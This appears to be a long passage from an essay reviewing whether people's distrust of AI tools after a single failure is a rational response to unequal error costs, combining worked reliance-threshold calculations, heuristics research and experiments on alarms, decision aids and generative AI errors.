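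She then uses the app to read bus timetables. Suppose that catching the wrong bus is five times as bad as stopping to ask someone when the app was right. She should then rely on the app if it is wrong less than 16.7% of the time, which it is if it reads timetables as accurately as menus. Over 100 timetables, relying on it would lose her 15 units. Because she now thinks the app is wrong 40% of the time, she refuses to use it and loses 97.

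At the museum her threshold is 50%, and her estimate of 40% still falls below it. The lowered belief would do no harm there if she followed the threshold exactly, but people are not so exact. In McKay and Efferson's model, a person usually picks the better option but picks the worse one more often as the gap between them narrows. At the noise level in their illustration, she would refuse about 6% of the app's museum translations with an accurate estimate and about 35% with her lowered one.

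Johnson and colleagues note that a bias that evolved to solve one problem can become active in others, as when loyalties that suited small groups undermine cooperation in large societies. If a system has one purpose and fairly constant stakes, as a smoke alarm does, a distorted belief about it has no other decisions to affect. The risk is greatest with a general-purpose assistant, since the same person may use it for a drug dose and a birthday message on the same morning. Yet people are also most likely to rely on a single overall impression of such an assistant, because keeping a separate record for each task would take so much effort.

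### Three beliefs behind one refusal

Whether people's beliefs really fall too far after a failure is a question that their refusals cannot settle. McKay and Efferson show this by adding uncertainty about the costs to their model. Let *p* be the chance of an error, as before. Let *q* be the chance that the costs are unequal at all, and *z* the cost ratio if they are. With probability 1 − *q* the ratio is 1, so on average it is 1 + *q*(*z* − 1). Putting this average into the reliance threshold gives the rule to refuse when

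p > 1 / [2 + q(z − 1)]

A bookkeeper uses an AI tool to enter invoices and thinks it gets 5% of them wrong. If her bank catches mismatched payments, a wrong entry is no worse than needlessly typing an invoice by hand. If the bank doesn't, it is 20 times as bad. She thinks the two possibilities equally likely. The tool then makes a mistake, and she stops using it. Any one of three changes could be the reason:

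| Her view | Estimated error rate | Reliance threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 5% | 8.7% | Rely |
| The tool errs twice as often as she thought | 10% | 8.7% | Refuse |
| An uncaught error is 40 times as bad, not 20 | 5% | 4.7% | Refuse |
| The bank certainly doesn't check | 5% | 4.8% | Refuse |

Only the first of these changes lowers her trust in the tool. She might reasonably learn the other two from a single bad payment, even if that payment is weak evidence of how often the tool goes wrong. She could also become more confident in the tool, putting its error rate at 4%, and still stop using it because she now thinks an uncaught error is 50 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 3.8%.

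An experiment on distrust therefore has to ask people how reliable they think the system is, and separately record whether they use it. It should ask both before and after the failure, because two people who see the same mistake can reasonably reach different estimates if their earlier experience differed. A low estimate is biased only if it is too low given that person's estimate before the failure.

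For a choice to show what someone believes, the options must also differ in average payoff. McKay and Efferson discuss a study in which people predicted hits and misses in a random sequence and behaved as if they expected streaks. Every way of guessing earned the same on average, so the guesses could not prove that anyone held a false belief. A similar problem arises with participants in the 2015 forecasting studies who were equally confident in the model and the human. By their own estimates, neither bet was better, so they gave up nothing by leaning towards the human.

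Researchers could vary the stakes to test whether unequal costs lower trust or only make people more cautious. They could show two groups the same record, including the same failure, and make misplaced trust 15 times as costly as misplaced distrust for one group and equally costly for the other. If costs affect only caution, both groups should give the same estimate of the system's reliability, but the high-stakes group should refuse to use it more often. If costs distort belief, the high-stakes group should also give a lower estimate. Researchers could then give everyone a task with the same system and equal, clearly stated costs. People who had only become more careful about costly mistakes would go back to using it, while people whose trust had fallen too far would be more likely to keep refusing.

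## When does giving up after one failure beat careful record-keeping?

To apply the reliance threshold, a user has to estimate how often a system errs and how bad each kind of mistake is, then revise her estimate as results come in. A much simpler rule is to use the system until it first fails, then stop. This one-failure rule ignores how often the system worked before it failed, but research on ecological rationality suggests that ignoring evidence can sometimes improve decisions.

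### Why ignoring evidence can help

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues developed the idea of ecological rationality in their work on heuristics, or rules of thumb. A heuristic is ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. In *Smart Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (2003) borrows Herbert Simon's image of a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. Gigerenzer complains that many psychologists study only the mind and count any neglect of information as a bias, without asking where the neglect does harm.

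Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that using less information can make judgements more accurate as well as quicker. The reason is statistical, and Gigerenzer's lecture slides on *Psychological AI* put it in a formula:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Bias here is error from a method's built-in assumptions, variance is error from reacting to the particular cases someone happens to have seen, and noise is whatever no method could predict. A flexible method has low bias because it makes few assumptions, but after a handful of cases it can mistake accidents for patterns. A rule that ignores most of the data is less prone to that mistake, so its total error may be lower even though its assumptions are crude.

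Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, used house prices to test a heuristic called take-the-best, which goes through the clues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that favours either option. It predicted better than linear regression when both had 20 cases to learn from, but the regression did better with 100.

"Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors" proves that take-the-best and another popular heuristic are equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior, meaning starting assumptions that no amount of data can shift. Weakening the second heuristic's assumptions so that the data counted for something improved its predictions in all 20 data sets tested. The paper argues that heuristics do well when their fixed assumptions happen to resemble the environment, but that giving the evidence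 reduced weight would work better than ignoring it.

People also may not get the stability expected from simple rules. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* reports an experiment in which the choices of people who used heuristics had more variance than those of people who reasoned in a roughly Bayesian way.

The one-failure rule also relies on the strong assumptions that every new system is worth trying and that a single failure is enough to reject it. Whether these are good assumptions depends on which systems a person encounters and how much their failures harm her.

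### Twenty uses of an unfamiliar system

Suppose good systems fail in 5% of uses and bad ones in 20%. A user has a new system, can't tell which kind it is, and will have 20 occasions to use it. She loses 10 units each time she wrongly trusts it and 1 unit each time she wrongly distrusts it.

If the system is good and she always uses it, she can expect one failure, a loss of 10. If she never uses it, she turns down 19 correct results, a loss of 19. The one-failure rule takes a little more work. The chance that a good system fails at least once in 20 uses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. She stops after the first failure, so her expected loss from misplaced trust is 0.64 × 10, or 6.4. On average she uses the system 12.8 times and refuses it 7.2 times. It would have been right in 95% of those refusals, which adds 6.8 and brings the total to 13.2. The same steps give the figures for a bad system:

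| Rule | Expected loss, good system | Expected loss, bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Always use | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| One-failure rule | 13.2 | 21.9 |
| Never use | 19.0 | 16.0 |

The one-failure rule isn't the best choice for either kind of system, but it avoids the worst result for both, which helps someone who doesn't know which kind she has. If a share *b* of the systems she meets are bad, her average loss is 10 + 30*b* if she always uses them, 13.2 + 8.7*b* under the one-failure rule, and 19 − 3*b* if she never uses them. The one-failure rule has the lowest loss when *b* is between about 15% and 49%, while always using the systems is better below that range and never using them is better above it.

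Giving up after one failure loses its advantage when both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If each mistake loses 1 unit, always using the system loses 1 unit when the system is good and 4 when it is bad, while the one-failure rule loses 7.5 and 13.0. Even a bad system is right four times out of five, so always using it loses less whatever the mix of good and bad systems.

More generally, the one-failure rule can be the best of the three only if the cost ratio is between 4 and 19. Below 4, both good and bad systems are worth using, and above 19 neither is, so she gains nothing by finding out which kind she has.

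The number of uses also matters. Over 200 uses, someone following the one-failure rule would abandon almost every good system, after 20 uses on average. Her expected loss with a good system would be 181, compared with 100 if she had kept it. If a quarter of systems were bad, the one-failure rule would do slightly worse overall than always using the system, with an expected loss of 177 compared with 175. She would also have ignored most of the evidence that 200 uses can provide for telling good systems from bad ones.

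The example lets her choose among only three crude rules, and it assumes that she notices every failure at once. In practice, a wrong summary or a faulty line of code can go unnoticed for months, and she can't apply the rule to a failure she doesn't see. The example also assumes that failures are independent, but they often repeat. A translation app that misreads the word for "almond" today will probably misread it tomorrow, which is a good reason to stop relying on it for that word but a weaker reason to give it up altogether.

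### The one-failure rule against a running count

Instead of giving up after one failure, a user can count successes and failures, estimate the error rate, and stop relying on the system when that estimate exceeds her threshold. At a cost ratio of 10, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. Suppose a quarter of the systems she meets are bad.

If she knows this and the two failure rates, she starts by expecting an error rate of 8.75%, just low enough to begin. Each success makes it more likely that the system is good, and a failure is four times as likely with a bad system as with a good one. She should therefore quit if the first failure comes before she has seen eight successes. If it comes later, she should carry on, and quit at a second failure unless she has seen at least 16 successes by then.

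Another user also counts, but she has no idea how reliable such systems tend to be. She starts with a uniform prior, so her first estimate is 50%. She has to see ten successes in a row before she relies on the system at all, and any failure within the 20 occasions will keep her from using it, or put an end to her use of it. Suppose, generously, that she can see at no cost how the system would have done on the occasions when she refuses it. The average losses are then:

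| Rule | Good system | Bad system | Average, one in four bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use | 10.0 | 40.0 | 17.5 |
| Never use | 19.0 | 16.0 | 18.3 |
| One-failure rule | 13.2 | 21.9 | 15.4 |
| Running count, rates known | 12.5 | 22.7 | 15.1 |
| Running count, nothing known | 16.8 | 16.6 | 16.8 |

The well-informed record-keeper does best, but only by about 2%. She and the follower of the one-failure rule act differently only if the first failure comes on the ninth use or later, when a failure is less revealing than an early one. A 2% improvement may not be worth the trouble of keeping records by hand.

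The uninformed record-keeper does worse than someone who keeps no records. Her calculations are correct, but she uses up half of her 20 occasions before she has enough evidence to act on. Parpart and colleagues describe a similar pattern, although their proofs are about other heuristics. The one-failure rule acts like a strong prior. Here that prior is close to the truth, because most systems are worth trying and an early failure is a fair sign of a bad one.

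The same prior could be a poor one in another environment. If only 5% of systems were bad, always using them would lose 11.5 units on average, while the one-failure rule would lose 13.7. The rule can therefore beat careful record-keeping when the record is short and the record-keeper knows little about such systems, as long as the rule's assumptions are roughly right.

### When the system may have changed

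All of these calculations assume that a good system stays good. Gigerenzer's case for attending to the latest event is strongest where that assumption fails. In *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023), he imagines a parent deciding whether a child should swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, there has been one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees. Then a neighbour reports that a crocodile ate her child in the river yesterday. The parent should now keep her own child out of the river because she has good reason to think it has changed, even though the tally still favours it by two accidents to twelve.

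Gigerenzer's main evidence is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-related doctor visits from Google searches. Google's engineers trained it on data from 2003 to 2007. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season, its estimates were too low for months. The engineers increased the number of variables from 45 to about 160, and its estimates were then too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared it with a rule that uses a single number, predicting that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. Between 2007 and 2015, the average error was 9% for the simple rule and 20% for Google's system.

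Like the one-failure rule, the flu rule discards old data, but it makes a new prediction every week, so one bad week affects only the next forecast. A user who treated an AI system the same way would refuse it after a failure and go back to it as soon as she saw it succeed. The flu results therefore support reacting quickly to recent events, but not giving up on a system for good.

A long tally does have the weakness Gigerenzer describes. Suppose a user has counted 10 failures in 200 uses, so that under a uniform prior she puts the error rate at 5.4%. An update then raises the system's failure rate to 20%. Her estimate takes about 68 more uses to pass 9.1%, and by then she has lost about 80 units more than if she had refused the system from the day of the update. Someone following the one-failure rule would stop after five uses of the altered system, on average, but would probably have quit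 before the update, since even a good system lasts only about 20 uses under that rule. A count that gives recent uses more weight would reduce both problems.

Gigerenzer draws a broader conclusion, which he calls the stable-world principle, that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. Chess and Go are his standard examples of stable situations. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, he said more bluntly that algorithms are "not good" when human behaviour is involved or when someone has to predict the future. If that were true, people would have reason to distrust AI in most of ordinary life even before it failed.

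AI's performance in 2026 partly fits the principle. AI systems have been very successful in mathematics, where the rules never change and a computer can check every step of a proof. But the blunter version of it no longer holds. Language models carry on open-ended conversations and write working software from loosely worded requests, and driverless taxis take passengers through city traffic. Nobody could list in advance everything that might happen in these tasks, and all of them involve human behaviour.

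The principle can't help a user decide beforehand which systems to doubt if any success counts as proof that the situation was stable. A defender could argue this way by saying that huge amounts of training data have made such tasks familiar, and therefore stable in the relevant sense. The evidence on forecasting is also less one-sided than the Google example suggests. In another flu comparison that Gigerenzer reports, none of the complex models beat the simple rule when predicting one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network predicted best at three to four weeks. And because Google Flu Trends closed in 2015, we can learn little from its failures about what current systems can do.

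A narrower lesson from the principle still seems sound: an old record is weaker evidence once conditions have changed. Developers often replace the model behind an AI product, and users may not notice. A failure just after an update, or on an unfamiliar kind of task, should therefore count for more than the same failure in the middle of a long run of similar work.

### Algorithm aversion as a clash of methods

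Researchers have already applied this way of thinking to algorithm aversion. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (Burton, Stein and Jensen, 2020) covers 61 articles published between 1950 and 2018 and groups the proposed causes and solutions under five themes. One of these, "divergent rationalities", concerns the mismatch between how algorithms and people reach decisions.

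Jason Burton made this argument in an earlier essay, The Decision Lab's *Algorithms for Simpler Decision-Making (2/2)* (2018). Designers build standard algorithms to find the best option, as if the possible outcomes and their probabilities were known. People usually have to decide without that knowledge, so they rely on heuristics. The algorithm gives its user a finished answer that she can only accept or reject, and Burton thinks that when the answer conflicts with her intuition, she generally follows her intuition.

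This explains some reluctance to use algorithms, but it doesn't fit the reaction to failure well. A clash of methods should put people off from the start. But in the 2015 forecasting experiments, most people who had not seen the model perform were willing to bet on it, while most of those who had were not. They had seen how accurate its forecasts were, not how it produced them. The argument also leaves out the costs of the two mistakes, so it can't show that sharp distrust is worth what people lose by it. Burton's proposed remedy is more useful. He suggests designing algorithms around step-by-step rules that people can follow, particularly fast-and-frugal trees.

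### How the order of exits sets the bias

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. Every question but the last has one answer that leads straight to a decision, called an exit, and another that leads to the next question. The last question has two exits, so the tree always reaches a decision. Paramedics in New York used such a tree to sort the injured on September 11, 2001. The first question is whether the person can walk. If so, the paramedic leaves that person until later and asks no more questions.

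Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, showed how such a tree can favour one kind of mistake over the other. They proved that if two trees use the same questions in the same order, the tree with the alarm exit at the first question where their exits differ will raise at least as many alarms as the other, both true and false, whatever the later exits are. For example, a tree with an alarm exit on its first question and none on the next three is at least as prone to alarms as a tree with the opposite arrangement.

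They illustrated this with data on 89 patients with chest pain, whom doctors had to send either to a coronary care unit or to an ordinary bed. In one version of the tree, the first exit led to an ordinary bed and the second to coronary care. This version scored −0.31 on a standard measure of bias, a lean towards coronary care. When the second exit led to an ordinary bed instead, the score was 0.37, a lean towards an ordinary bed.

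Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI assistant's answer could use a tree like this:

1. Has the assistant got a question of this kind wrong before? If yes, refuse the answer. If no, go on.
2. Does the source it cites fail to support the answer? If yes, refuse. If no, go on.
3. Does the answer conflict with something she knows? If yes, refuse. If no, rely on it.

The first question includes the one-failure rule, but applies it only to questions of the same kind. She can reverse the bias by changing that question's exit. She then relies on the answer at once if the assistant has not got such a question wrong before, and otherwise goes on to the other two questions, which stay the same. A past failure now leads her to check the answer instead of rejecting it.

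Suppose each question gives a warning for 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, independently of the other questions. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong.

| | First exit: refuse | First exit: rely |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she relies on | 3 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Right answers she refuses | 591 of 900 | 138 of 900 |
| Total loss at a cost ratio of 10 | 618 | 501 |
| Total loss at a cost ratio of 20 | 645 | 864 |

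With the original tree, she relies on very few wrong answers but rejects about two-thirds of the right ones. With the changed exit, she relies on more than a third of the wrong answers but rejects only 15% of the right ones.

Luan and colleagues think that people can choose a suitable tree if they know roughly how the consequences of the two mistakes compare, which would help users who can't put a number on the harm from either. Their simulations also suggest that trees can manage with little experience, since a statistical model that combined all the clues needed about 200 cases to learn from before it overtook the trees. But they assumed that the two kinds of case were equally common, and a useful AI system gives far fewer wrong answers than right ones. In this example, the more suspicious tree is the better choice only if misplaced trust is more than 13.5 times as harmful as misplaced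 distrust. If it were 10 times as harmful, a user who knew only that misplaced trust was the worse mistake would wrongly choose the more suspicious tree.

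## Do people's reactions to machine errors follow the costs?

If people distrust machines to limit their losses, they should rely on them less when misplaced trust would do more harm, and more when misplaced distrust would. A traveller with one minute to catch the last train loses almost nothing by believing her app's translation of the platform sign, since she would miss the train anyway if she stopped to ask. If misplaced distrust is ten times as harmful as misplaced trust, she should follow the app even if she thinks it is probably wrong, as long as she puts the chance of error below about 91%.

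Cases like the train, where refusing a poor system is the worse mistake, are the better test of whether people weigh one error against the other. People might avoid machines whose errors are serious simply because they are nervous about using machines when anything important is at stake. But that nervousness would not make them more willing to use a poor system in cases like the train.

### The cost of an error and the cost of a check

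An experiment on age and decision aids varied both the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of checking. Sixteen people aged 65 to 74 and sixteen aged 18 to 28 did a counting task with an aid that was sometimes wrong. They could accept the aid's answer or do the count themselves. The experimenters measured reliance as the share of trials on which a participant agreed with the aid without counting.

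Suppose a wrong answer costs *E*, checking the aid's answer by counting costs *V*, and counting always gives the right answer. A participant who checks a correct answer wastes *V*, so C_D = *V*. One who accepts a wrong answer loses *E* but saves *V*, so C_T = *E* − *V*. The reliance threshold, C_D / (C_T + C_D), is therefore *V*/*E*. If an error costs 10 points and a check costs 1, participants do better on average by counting whenever the chance that the aid is wrong exceeds 10%.

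Participants relied on the aid less when errors cost more, as the theory predicts. But according to the study's abstract, they relied on it more when the cost of checking fell, although a lower *V* lowers the threshold and should have led them to check more. Unless the abstract reports the direction backwards, their response to the cost of checking was the opposite of what the theory predicts. They also tended to use the aid less than the costs warranted.

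The younger adults changed their behaviour more than the older ones as the costs changed. The researchers suggest that the older adults may have been less able to keep track of the costs, and they advise designers to state explicitly the costs of relying on an aid. That advice fits the colour-guessing game in Zurich, where people who knew the payoffs shifted their guesses by about the right amount. However, with sixteen people per group, the study is weak evidence about age. It also measured overall reliance, which doesn't show how anyone reacted to a particular failure.

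### Higher stakes without a higher ratio

Many experiments raise the stakes of a decision without making one error worse relative to the other. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 students in Wolfsburg, Germany, to imagine running a business that sold one of six services: driving passengers, reading MRI scans, assessing criminal case files, matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. Each student saw one service and gave the work either to an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time or to human experts who succeeded 60% of the time. A card drawn from a real pack determined whether the work succeeded, and success paid €4 whatever the service. Choosing the experts therefore cut a student's expected bonus from €2.80 to €2.40.

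Of the students assigned driving, scans or case files, 50.7% chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% of those assigned the other services (p = 0.014). The students had also rated how serious a failure would be from 0 to 10, and each extra point was associated with a 3.9 percentage point lower chance of choosing the algorithm (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would concentrate harder on a grave decision and notice that the algorithm was better.

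People avoided the algorithm where its failures would do more harm, but this doesn't support the defence, because the human experts' failures would do more harm there too. A misread scan hurts the patient whether a doctor or an algorithm misreads it. If a failure does harm *H*, the algorithm's expected harm is 0.3*H* and the experts' is 0.4*H*, so the algorithm is better however large *H* is. Someone trying to limit harm would have chosen the algorithm as readily for the scans as for the recipes.

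The defender could reply that a death caused by a machine is worse than one caused by a doctor, perhaps because nobody can be held accountable for it. On these figures, choosing the experts makes sense only if a failure by the algorithm is more than 4/3 as bad as a failure by a person. That view is plausible, and people may hold it about MRI scans but not about recipes. Filiz and colleagues didn't ask about this, so their data can't show whether the students who chose the experts thought this way.

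The students may also have doubted that computers could drive as well as the instructions claimed. The stated success rates were the same for driving as for weather forecasting, but the students knew that computers already forecast the weather. When Filiz and colleagues regrouped the services by how commonly machines already did the work, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). With only six services, the study can't fully separate the effect of how grave a task is from the effect of how familiar its automation is. Filiz and colleagues also cite earlier work by Renier and colleagues, who varied how much harm an algorithm's error did to the people affected, such as a wrongly refused loan or job, and found no effect on aversion. The Wolfsburg students also didn't see an algorithm fail, so their choices show reluctance to start using one rather than a tendency to drop one after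 a mistake.

### Severe mistakes and unlucky ones

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 participants looked at 14 images along with an AI classifier's classifications. They played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Some groups saw no mistakes, and the rest saw one, in which the classifier flagged a harmless image as dangerous. The mistake came on the first image, the last image or a random one. An earlier panel of 117 people had judged whether it was severe or mild.

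Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.03 in the groups assigned severe mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned mild ones. The paper reports an effect size of 0.04 for severity, which would be small to moderate, but its test statistic, F(1, 348) = 4.28, implies about 0.012. The gap was larger when the mistakes came on the last image, where average trust was 2.72 for severe mistakes and 3.35 for mild ones. Most of that difference came from the military version, where people who saw a severe mistake at the end rated the classifier 0.85 points lower than people who saw none. In the social media version, the corresponding gap was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the interaction between severity and timing weakened to p = 0.08.

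A person counting successes and failures would have reached the same estimate in every group that saw a mistake, because each of those groups saw 13 successes and one failure, and their order doesn't affect the count. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimated error rate is 12.5%. Giving a late failure more weight makes some sense if the classifier might have changed, but that can't explain why a severe late mistake damaged trust more than a mild late one.

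Cost management might explain it. Someone who sees the classifier mistake something harmless for a serious threat learns that its errors can be worse than she thought. She could sensibly become less willing to rely on it, even if she still thinks it errs no more often than before. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," which is almost exactly what one would expect if the defence were right. Yet Freel and colleagues define trust as an intention to accept vulnerability, so a low rating could reflect a low opinion of the classifier's accuracy, caution about using it, or both. Participants also had no money at stake and never had to choose between the classifier and a fallback.

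A different explanation is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result was partly luck. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) illustrates it with two patients whom a diagnostic system wrongly rates as low risk for colon cancer. One is anxious and well insured, gets a colonoscopy anyway, and survives. The other can't afford one and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but the second patient will probably think much worse of it.

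To test this, Yang and colleagues had 75 people view 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, pick which of two pictures they had seen before. After each first choice, an aid recommended an answer. Participants then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. When participants were right at first and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by an average of 3.7 points if they kept their answer and 5.0 points if they switched. The difference is modest (d = 0.36), and participants chose whether to switch. They may have switched when they trusted the aid more, so their trust had further to fall.

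Outcome bias and cost management lead to similar behaviour, since in both cases people react more strongly to failures that do more damage. But someone with outcome bias responds to what the last error did, while someone managing costs responds to what the next one might do. A near miss should therefore worry the cost manager as much as an accident if both reveal the same danger. In the picture task, a wrong final answer always carried the same penalty, so participants who ended up wrong had learned nothing new about the costs, and their extra loss of trust looks like outcome bias. This reaction limits losses poorly, because it leads people to distrust a machine sharply after a minor slip that happened to do damage and to forgive a dangerous error that happened to do none.

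Yang and colleagues also found that failures moved trust more than successes did. Wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points, and correct advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. Someone who simply kept a running average of the system's accuracy would show the same pattern, which researchers on automation often call a negativity bias. When the average is *r*, one more failure moves it *r*/(1 − *r*) times as far as one more success would. At 80% accuracy, the middle level in this experiment, a failure should therefore move it four times as far as a success. In the two comparisons that Yang and colleagues made, failures moved trust about 2.6 and 3.1 times as far. Trust ratings aren't probabilities, so the ratios needn't match exactly, but nothing in these figures suggests that people overreacted to failures.

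### False alarms and misses

Alarms allow a closer test because they can fail in two ways with different consequences. They may sound when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is. Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting because an alarm has sounded, and "reliance" to mean taking no precautions because it is silent. "Reliance" usually has a broader meaning, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second behavior.

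Complying with an alarm and relying on a machine's silence each have their own cost ratio. A baggage screener who complies with a false alarm wastes a few minutes searching a bag, but one who relies on a false silence may let a weapon through. If her trust follows these costs, she should tolerate many false alarms but distrust the machine's silence after very few misses. The story of the boy who cried wolf describes the opposite reaction, in which people stop heeding an alarm after too many false ones.

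Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared false alarms with misses in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range on half of the trials. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was right on only 60% of trials. The imperfect alarm's errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another.

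False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students with the false-alarm-prone system were worse at telling real faults from normal readings than students with the miss-prone system or no alarm. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. They were also worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect alarm, even before any alarm had sounded on a trial. Their system never missed a fault, so they could have relied on its silence, but Dixon and colleagues take the joystick result as a sign that they were watching the gauge instead.

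This looks like distrust spreading from the alarm's real weakness to something it did perfectly. But students who watched the gauge from the start may have been preparing to judge an alarm that would almost certainly come, since it sounded on 72 of the 80 trials and 32 of those alarms were false. Other researchers have not found this spread. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, reported that among 88 people doing a simulated flight task, false alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance on silence.

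Dixon and colleagues did not vary the costs, though they noted that earlier findings might depend on how costly people thought each kind of error was. A simpler explanation is that people notice a false alarm but can easily overlook a miss. A later pair of experiments tested this with simulated baggage X-rays. The aid gave every verdict as a text message, and participants learned the right answer after each bag, so both errors were equally visible. False alarms still led to worse performance and less use of the aid than misses did. In the second experiment, the researchers reworded the false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements, and the gap between the two kinds of error shrank. The new wording did not change the cost of a mistake, so if costs governed people's reactions, the gap should have stayed the same.

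The experiment that comes nearest to reversing the costs also involves baggage screening. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) used a points system to push some participants to report weapons readily, others to report them reluctantly, and others neither way. Participants worked alone or with an aid prone to either false alarms or misses. A screener should mind the aid's misses most when the points make a missed weapon the worse mistake, and its false alarms most when they make a needless report the worse mistake.

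People's reactions did not reverse in this way. They identified bags with a weapon faster when they had the miss-prone aid, regardless of how the points were weighted. False alarms and misses showed no general difference in their effects on speed or accuracy, so the experiment also failed to replicate the earlier finding that false alarms are worse. These results are evidence against the idea that people adjust their distrust to the costs of errors. The evidence is weaker than a direct test would provide, because speed and accuracy only indirectly measure reliance on an aid. A screener might change how often she overrules the aid without becoming faster or slower.

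Chancey and Handley measured trust separately from behaviour, and told participants in a high-risk group that doing badly would mean staying longer without extra pay. As in Wolfsburg, this raised the penalty for every kind of error together. Chancey (2016), *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation that also reports on 88 participants, found that people trusted the more reliable system more. Specific components of trust helped to explain the link between false alarms and people's responses, but only in the high-risk group. When little was at stake, people's opinions of the alarm had less to do with how they responded to it. This gives the defence some support, because it suggests that people consult their beliefs more carefully when a mistake will be penalised, but it gives no sign that higher stakes made those beliefs more pessimistic.

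### What people do after many failures

If an alarm is all a person has to go on, the best policy is usually to act every time it sounds or never, depending on whether the chance of real danger is then high enough to justify acting. Many people instead respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, a habit called probability matching. If 70% of alarms are true and both mistakes are equally bad, someone who acts on all of them is right 70% of the time, but someone who acts on a random 70% is right only 58% of the time. In a 1993 experiment that Schuler and Yang describe in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, just under 10% of participants adopted an all-or-nothing policy. They followed an alarm that was right 75% of the time and ignored one that was right 25% of the time, which was the best policy if the two mistakes were about equally bad.

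People may get better at this with practice. Schuler and Yang had 41 students steer a simulated drone while checking photographs for human figures, with an aid that announced "danger" or "safe". The students could see only one display at a time, so they had to look away from the steering display to check the photographs. Over 100 trials, the aid made nine false alarms and 11 misses. It was right 70% of the time when it announced "danger" and 84% of the time when it announced "safe". The students got feedback on their performance after every trial.

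| Trials | Acted on an alarm without checking | Accepted "safe" without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 29% | 44% |
| 26–50 | 42% | 57% |
| 51–75 | 53% | 63% |
| 76–100 | 54% | 65% |

By the end, these students had each seen about 20 failures, and they depended on the aid more than at the start. Their detection score per quarter fell only slightly, from 102 to 99 points, while their steering score rose from 156 to 202. Some of that improvement must have come from practice at steering, but they were also spending less time on checks.

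The students also checked more after alarms, when checking was worth more. A wrong answer about the photographs scored nothing and a right one scored up to 5 points, so accepting a "danger" announcement unchecked lost at most 1.5 points on average, and accepting "safe" unchecked lost about 0.8. In the last quarter, 20 of the 41 students accepted "safe" unchecked more than nine times in ten, and six did so less than one time in ten. After alarms, 15 or 16 students were at each extreme. Schuler and Yang call the low extreme "disuse", but it includes students who checked every alarm and then acted on the true ones, which isn't harmful distrust.

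If people brought a habit of sharp distrust into the 2015 forecasting studies, it should fade with repeated choices and feedback. Wariness did fade over 100 short trials in this study, but the students had to keep working with the aid. Someone who deletes an app after its first mistake gets no further experience with it that could reduce their distrust.

### Errors by generative AI

Most of this evidence concerns simple aids that gave one of two answers. The systems people now use write documents and code, and their failures are harder to predict because they can fail at a task a child could do after succeeding at one few adults could. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, studied how 577 American adults reacted to such errors. Participants watched an AI tool try to create ten diagrams from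 another person's written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

Participants then bid for the right to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it produced the intended diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the chance was worth to them. People who had seen one failure bid $0.27 on average, those who had seen three bid $0.24, and those who had seen five bid $0.21. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

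This is a mild reaction. Someone who expected the tool to keep its demonstrated success rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to $0.45 after one failure, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, but participants' bids fell by only six. If anything, they responded too little to the tool's record. Bids were also low among those who had seen nine successes out of ten, as if they expected to succeed only 54% of the time. They may have distrusted the tool, doubted the instructions they had to write for it, or disliked gambling. Because every group saw at least one failure, the experiment can't show the effect of the first.

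Anthis and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the task, how much they expected AI to help them in general. Failures on easy diagrams lowered that expectation more than failures on hard ones did, although the effect was small. The bids showed no such difference, which hints that people can come to think less of AI and still pay about the same to use it.

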